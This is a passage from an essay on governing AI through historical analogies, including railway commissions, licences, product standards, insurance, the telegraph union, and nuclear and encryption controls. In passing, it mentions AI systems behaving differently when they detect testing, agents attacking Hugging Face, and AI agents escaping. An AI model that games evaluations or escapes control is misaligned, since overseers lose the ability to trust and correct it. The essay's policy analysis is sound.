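Printing's effect on religion is easier to demonstrate. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin compared European cities and estimated that those with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. He used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg built his press, to account for the possibility that cities with presses were already different. Religious division helped cause the English war, so printing probably contributed indirectly. But the war came nearly two centuries after Gutenberg's press,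 and many other things could have prevented it or caused it sooner. The precedent is a reason to expect AI to cause political conflict, but a government can't use it to predict when that conflict will happen or whether it will leave the state stronger.

### What an automated state would still need

An automated government would still depend on electricity, chips and technicians. Bullock and colleagues cite an estimate that power and chip manufacturing are the most immediate limits on building larger AI models. In principle, a few thousand power and data-centre workers might be able to stop a country's AI systems. But a government can guard, pay or replace a few thousand people much more easily than the huge numbers who went on strike in Russia in 1905.

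Chips would give outsiders more influence than they would give citizens. Most countries import their advanced chips, so a foreign government could cut off the supply. That would be a slow way to stop a dictator, because the chips he already had could keep working for years.

Governments could also choose to keep people in command. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience.

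In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is harder to make about drones or police surveillance, where each side gains from acting faster and outsiders can't easily check who made a decision. Requiring a human commander also does little to stop a commander who is planning a coup. To guard against that, the rule would need to keep enough people in the chain of command for some of them to refuse.

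Citizens will also have AI, which could help them encrypt messages, understand legislation or organise a nationwide protest. Bullock and colleagues expect a contest between governments that use AI to watch people and people who use it to hide. But hiding doesn't put pressure on a government, and even a well-organised strike works only if the government or employers need the strikers. People who want legal limits on automated police and armies therefore have a better chance of winning them while governments still depend on human officers and soldiers.

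## Whether past forms of regulation fit AI

Governments controlled railways, telegraphs and cars mostly through expert commissions, licences for operators, safety standards for products, liability backed by insurance, and technical agreements between countries. Each method worked because the technology had some feature that made supervision possible. For example, inspectors can examine the wreckage of a train crash, and authorities can identify a driver by name and address. AI has only some of these features.

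| Form | What made it work | Does AI supply it? | Closest arrangement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | Equipment and accounts that officials could inspect | Partly, but developers hold the best evidence | The EU's AI Office |
| Licences | An identifiable person in control | For large developers, but not for everyone who runs a model | No general licence |
| Product standards | Few makers and repeatable tests | Few leading makers, but no settled tests | EU rules for high-risk systems; audits |
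| Liability with insurance | Frequent, small accidents | For everyday harms, but not for catastrophes | Existing law on negligence and faulty products |
| Technical union | Every member gained by joining | For sharing warnings, but much less for restraint | The US-China dialogue |

### Expert commissions

The American railway commission needed 25 years to secure its power to see the railway companies' accounts. The European Union has moved faster with AI. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

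The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers how they secure their models, who outside the company tests them, and how they monitor them after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself.

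Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again in November about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since.

Regulators can ask developers for information more easily than they can check it. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the law's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify details such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. The EU does have a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

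But most AI expertise is in the companies. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that about 70 percent of people who complete a doctorate in AI now go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. In 2021 Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory as the US government allocated to all academic AI research outside defence. An AI commission will find it harder to match the expertise of the companies it supervises than a railway commission did, since the latter could hire clerks who understood accounts as well as the railways' own clerks.

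An American AI commission would also be less independent than the railway commission was. Caputo reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A president could now replace an AI regulator for being too strict.

### Licences for operators

A driving licence works because one person controls the car and the police can stop that person. With AI, whoever is in control could be the company that trained the model, the firm that built a product with it, or the customer who gave it a task. If the developer released the model for anyone to download, it could be almost anybody.

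Large developers are easy to identify, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for regulation modelled partly on the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American pilots and approves aircraft designs. Nuclear power offers a stricter precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some recommend "affirmative safety", under which a developer would have to show that its risks were below a fixed limit before going ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the system. But engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps fail from long records of similar pumps, and nobody has comparable records for a newly released AI model.

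The EU places duties on developers instead of licensing them in this way. Arab48 points out that releasing a model openly doesn't exempt its developer from the duties for the most powerful models. These duties cover the company that makes the model, but not every criminal who later downloads it.

Requiring AI agents to carry an identifier, like a car's number plate, may be less burdensome than requiring them to pass the equivalent of a driving test. The identifier would lead back to a responsible company, so victims would know whom to contact. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI announced it. Criminals would remove the identifier, as car thieves change number plates, but it would still help with accidents involving agents from companies that follow the law.

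### Safety standards for products

Governments made cars safer by regulating a few manufacturers, and leading AI models also come from a few companies. A developer can at once improve every copy of a model it hosts, whereas old cars stay on the road for years.

Deciding what counts as safe is harder for AI than for cars. Crash testers can expect much the same result from two identical cars, but an AI system may do well on a test and badly in actual use, or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

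Europe has already had trouble with standards. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or control medical devices. In July 2026 an amending law postponed these requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, which arrived late, and partly to slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

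A narrow ban needs much less preparation. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Officials can recognise an app that undresses people in photographs without measuring a model's general reliability.

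Where no agreed standard exists, governments can have outsiders audit the company instead. Illinois has adopted an audit law for AI developers, and California has adopted a law to create a registry of AI auditors. Audits can find weak controls even when nobody can say precisely how safe a model is. But they work badly if the company chooses and pays the auditor, because the auditor then has a reason to be lenient, and a registry doesn't remove that reason.

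The White House accord of September 2026, signed by the heads of six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also relies on auditors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, it calls for controls that stop AI products from hacking outside systems, an internal team to check those controls, independent outside auditors and a committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary and doesn't mention government oversight. By contrast, Charles Francis Adams Jr., who relied on publicity to make Massachusetts railways behave, worked for the state and could publish what he found.

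### Liability and insurance

Courts held railway companies responsible for crashes long before regulators could prevent them, and Britain has made drivers carry insurance since the 1930s. Liability backed by insurance suits accidents that are frequent, small and similar. If a million drivers each have a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 pounds of damage in a year, their insurer can expect about 10,000 claims totalling 100 million pounds. It can cover them by charging each driver 100 pounds plus expenses. It can also charge careless drivers more, which gives them a reason to drive more carefully.

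Many harms from AI could fit this pattern, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice or an agent that deletes a customer's records. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in an article quoted by the Los Angeles Times that AI companies are already subject to longstanding laws, including those on defective products. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout rejects the idea that a company escapes responsibility because it didn't intend its AI to break into something.

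Insurance would not work for an AI catastrophe. If an AI company had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage, a fair premium would be a billion dollars a year. But the insurer would need a thousand years of premiums to cover one disaster, and nobody could check the 1 in 1,000 estimate against past claims. Without insurance, the company would go bankrupt long before it compensated everyone, so the threat of lawsuits would deter it less than it should.

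Governments faced this problem with nuclear power. Hatz describes laws that make the operator of a nuclear plant responsible for an accident, often limit how much it must pay, and require insurance or a government guarantee. These laws give victims someone to claim from, but taxpayers bear some of the risk and the operator has less reason to be careful. AI also makes it harder to choose who should pay, because thousands of people may have altered and passed on a downloaded model before it causes harm, whereas a nuclear plant has one operator and stays in one place.

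Insurers could still help with everyday risks by paying for inspections. In the 1890s, American insurers began to fund tests of electrical equipment because they had to pay for the fires it caused. The laboratory that ran the tests became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark is still on many appliances. An auditor who works for the insurer has more reason to find faults than one who works for the developer.

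### Agreements between countries

The closest recent equivalent to the International Telegraph Union, whose members all gained by joining, is the dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements are nearly identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI".

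Before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue resembles the telegraph union in that both sides gain from cooperating and give up little to do so. Both countries benefit from a warning that AI agents have escaped, and giving one does the sender little harm unless it reveals secrets.

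Restraint is harder. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That extends their countries' 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but it is easy to satisfy, since one officer approving a machine-written plan would count as human involvement. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported on 20 November that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and that the United States had not yet published its own account. Days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

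The telegraph union's members also mostly owned their networks, so they could keep their promises. Governments don't own the leading AI companies, and Chesterman sees a "catastrophic mismatch" between those with the power to govern AI and those with an interest in doing so. He cites a United Nations report on several prominent international efforts to govern AI. Seven wealthy countries had joined all of them, and more than a hundred countries had joined none. The EU is trying to involve more countries through the United Nations and other forums, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board.

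### Why objects are easier to control than information

Many proposals for AI borrow from technologies newer than the car. The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The first four rows of the table give Vermeer's assessments. The last two rows apply the same criteria to an AI model before and after its developer lets people download it.

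| Technology | Serious security or safety risk | Hard to enter the field | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leading AI model, before release | Disputed | Yes | Chips and data centres |
| The same model, once downloadable | Disputed | No | Few |

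Physical assets are easier to control than information because they are scarce, take up space and can be in only one place. An inspector can weigh a country's enriched uranium and notice if some is missing, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a file, and a government can't take back a leaked secret. President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer notes that only ten have ever had them, and South Africa later gave them up. Dozens more could have built or bought them, so political choices mattered as well as control of uranium.

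Controlling encryption went much worse for the US government. In the 1970s academics invented a method that let strangers exchange secret messages, and the National Security Agency worried that it would no longer be able to read foreign communications. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined people got it anyway, while American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. A 1996 report criticized the restrictions, and the government removed most of them within a few years. But some standards had included deliberately weak encryption for export, and in 2023 researchers found a resulting flaw in radios that emergency services use.

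Specialists in genetic engineering once restrained themselves. In the early 1970s scientists worried that bacteria with altered DNA might spread cancer, and they paused some experiments. About 140 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work. The pause held because the field was small and its members agreed about the danger. The field later grew larger and more commercial, and its members could not agree on whether to alter human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. AI is more like the later case. When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many who had signed the appeal ignored it.

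Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive and dependent on special equipment, governments could borrow from nuclear controls. If it poses little risk, they could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers cooperation like that among genetic engineers to export controls like those on encryption. This is sensible, but it treats these as alternative futures, when a single model could go from expensive to cheap within months of its release. For such a model, governments would need controls on data centres while companies train it, and other measures once people can copy it.

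### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI has thousands of uses, unlike a bomb, that private companies lead its development, and that no event has united governments about its dangers as Hiroshima did about the bomb's. Controlling chips is also less effective than controlling uranium, because chips aren't radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because AI models can be downloaded.

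Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show what won't work. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968, when the two countries could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An American proposal to limit AI while China is short of chips could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a column in The Irish Times, calls for an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China anyway, though it predicts that the effort to regulate AI will fail.

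### Regulating effects or the technology

Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that governments should regulate AI's effects on people instead of AI itself. It compares regulating a technology to "regulating the wind" and regulating its effects to stormproofing houses. It says governments regulated the railways' effects, such as prices and workers' safety, but not their tracks and switches, and regulated the fairness of access to telegraph wires but not the wires themselves.

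Regulating how a technology is used, rather than the technology itself, has advantages. A law against unfair lending applies whether a clerk, a formula or a language model rejects the loan, and it doesn't go out of date when the model changes. But the historical claim behind this principle is wrong. Britain regulated train brakes and the United States regulated steering columns because punishing companies afterward had not prevented enough crashes.

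People who want earlier rules reply that some AI harms could be too large to learn from afterwards. Regulation has often come very late. The Los Angeles Times gives the example of black lung. Doctors identified the disease in miners in the mid-nineteenth century, but the US government didn't regulate the coal dust that causes it until 1969. Amodei thinks a similar delay with AI might make regulation useless. The Brookings essay concedes that AI's speed removes much of the time that earlier governments had to catch up.

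Acting early has its own problem, which Vermeer describes using the work of the scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change, but the harm it will do often becomes clear only after it has become hard to change. The export controls on encryption are an example of a government acting early on a mistaken guess.

The choice should therefore depend on the harm. If an AI system wrongly rejects loans, a regulator can find the pattern, compensate people and write a better rule. If a model might help someone make a deadly virus, testing it before release is worth the cost and the occasional false alarm. Regulators can also learn about large accidents from small ones, if companies report the small ones. Some of the work that Hatz reviews recommends copying the reporting systems of aviation and nuclear power, and having developers decide in advance which events they must report.

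### AI as a regulator's tool

Caputo thinks AI could also improve regulation. Like the railway commission, any agency with enough expertise to govern a complicated technology becomes hard for judges, legislators and voters to supervise. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap". American law has responded by requiring agencies to explain their decisions at ever greater length, which has slowed the agencies without making their decisions much easier to follow. For example, the government took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It dealt with 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule.

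AI could sort the comments for the agency and help a judge find the few assumptions that the new number depends on. Earlier office technology produced more records for people to read, whereas AI can do some of the reading. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

Caputo proposes three legal changes to keep such uses under control. An agency would have to keep a file on each AI system that contributes to a decision, recording its purpose, test results and versions. If an update changed the system's decisions enough to amount to a new rule, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. For example, if a new version of a benefits system began to refuse applicants whom the old one had accepted, the agency could not treat the update as routine maintenance. Finally, courts would defer to an agency because it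 had properly audited its AI, rather than because of its expertise.

These are practical ideas, and one audit could cover thousands of similar decisions. But a judge who can't follow an agency's reasoning may not be able to tell whether an AI summary of it is right. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had this problem with the OpenAI model that read most of the records for them. A regulator could reduce the risk by comparing results from rival companies' models and having people check a random sample of them.

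A regulator using AI to read a company's records would still need a legal right to see them, as the railway commission did.
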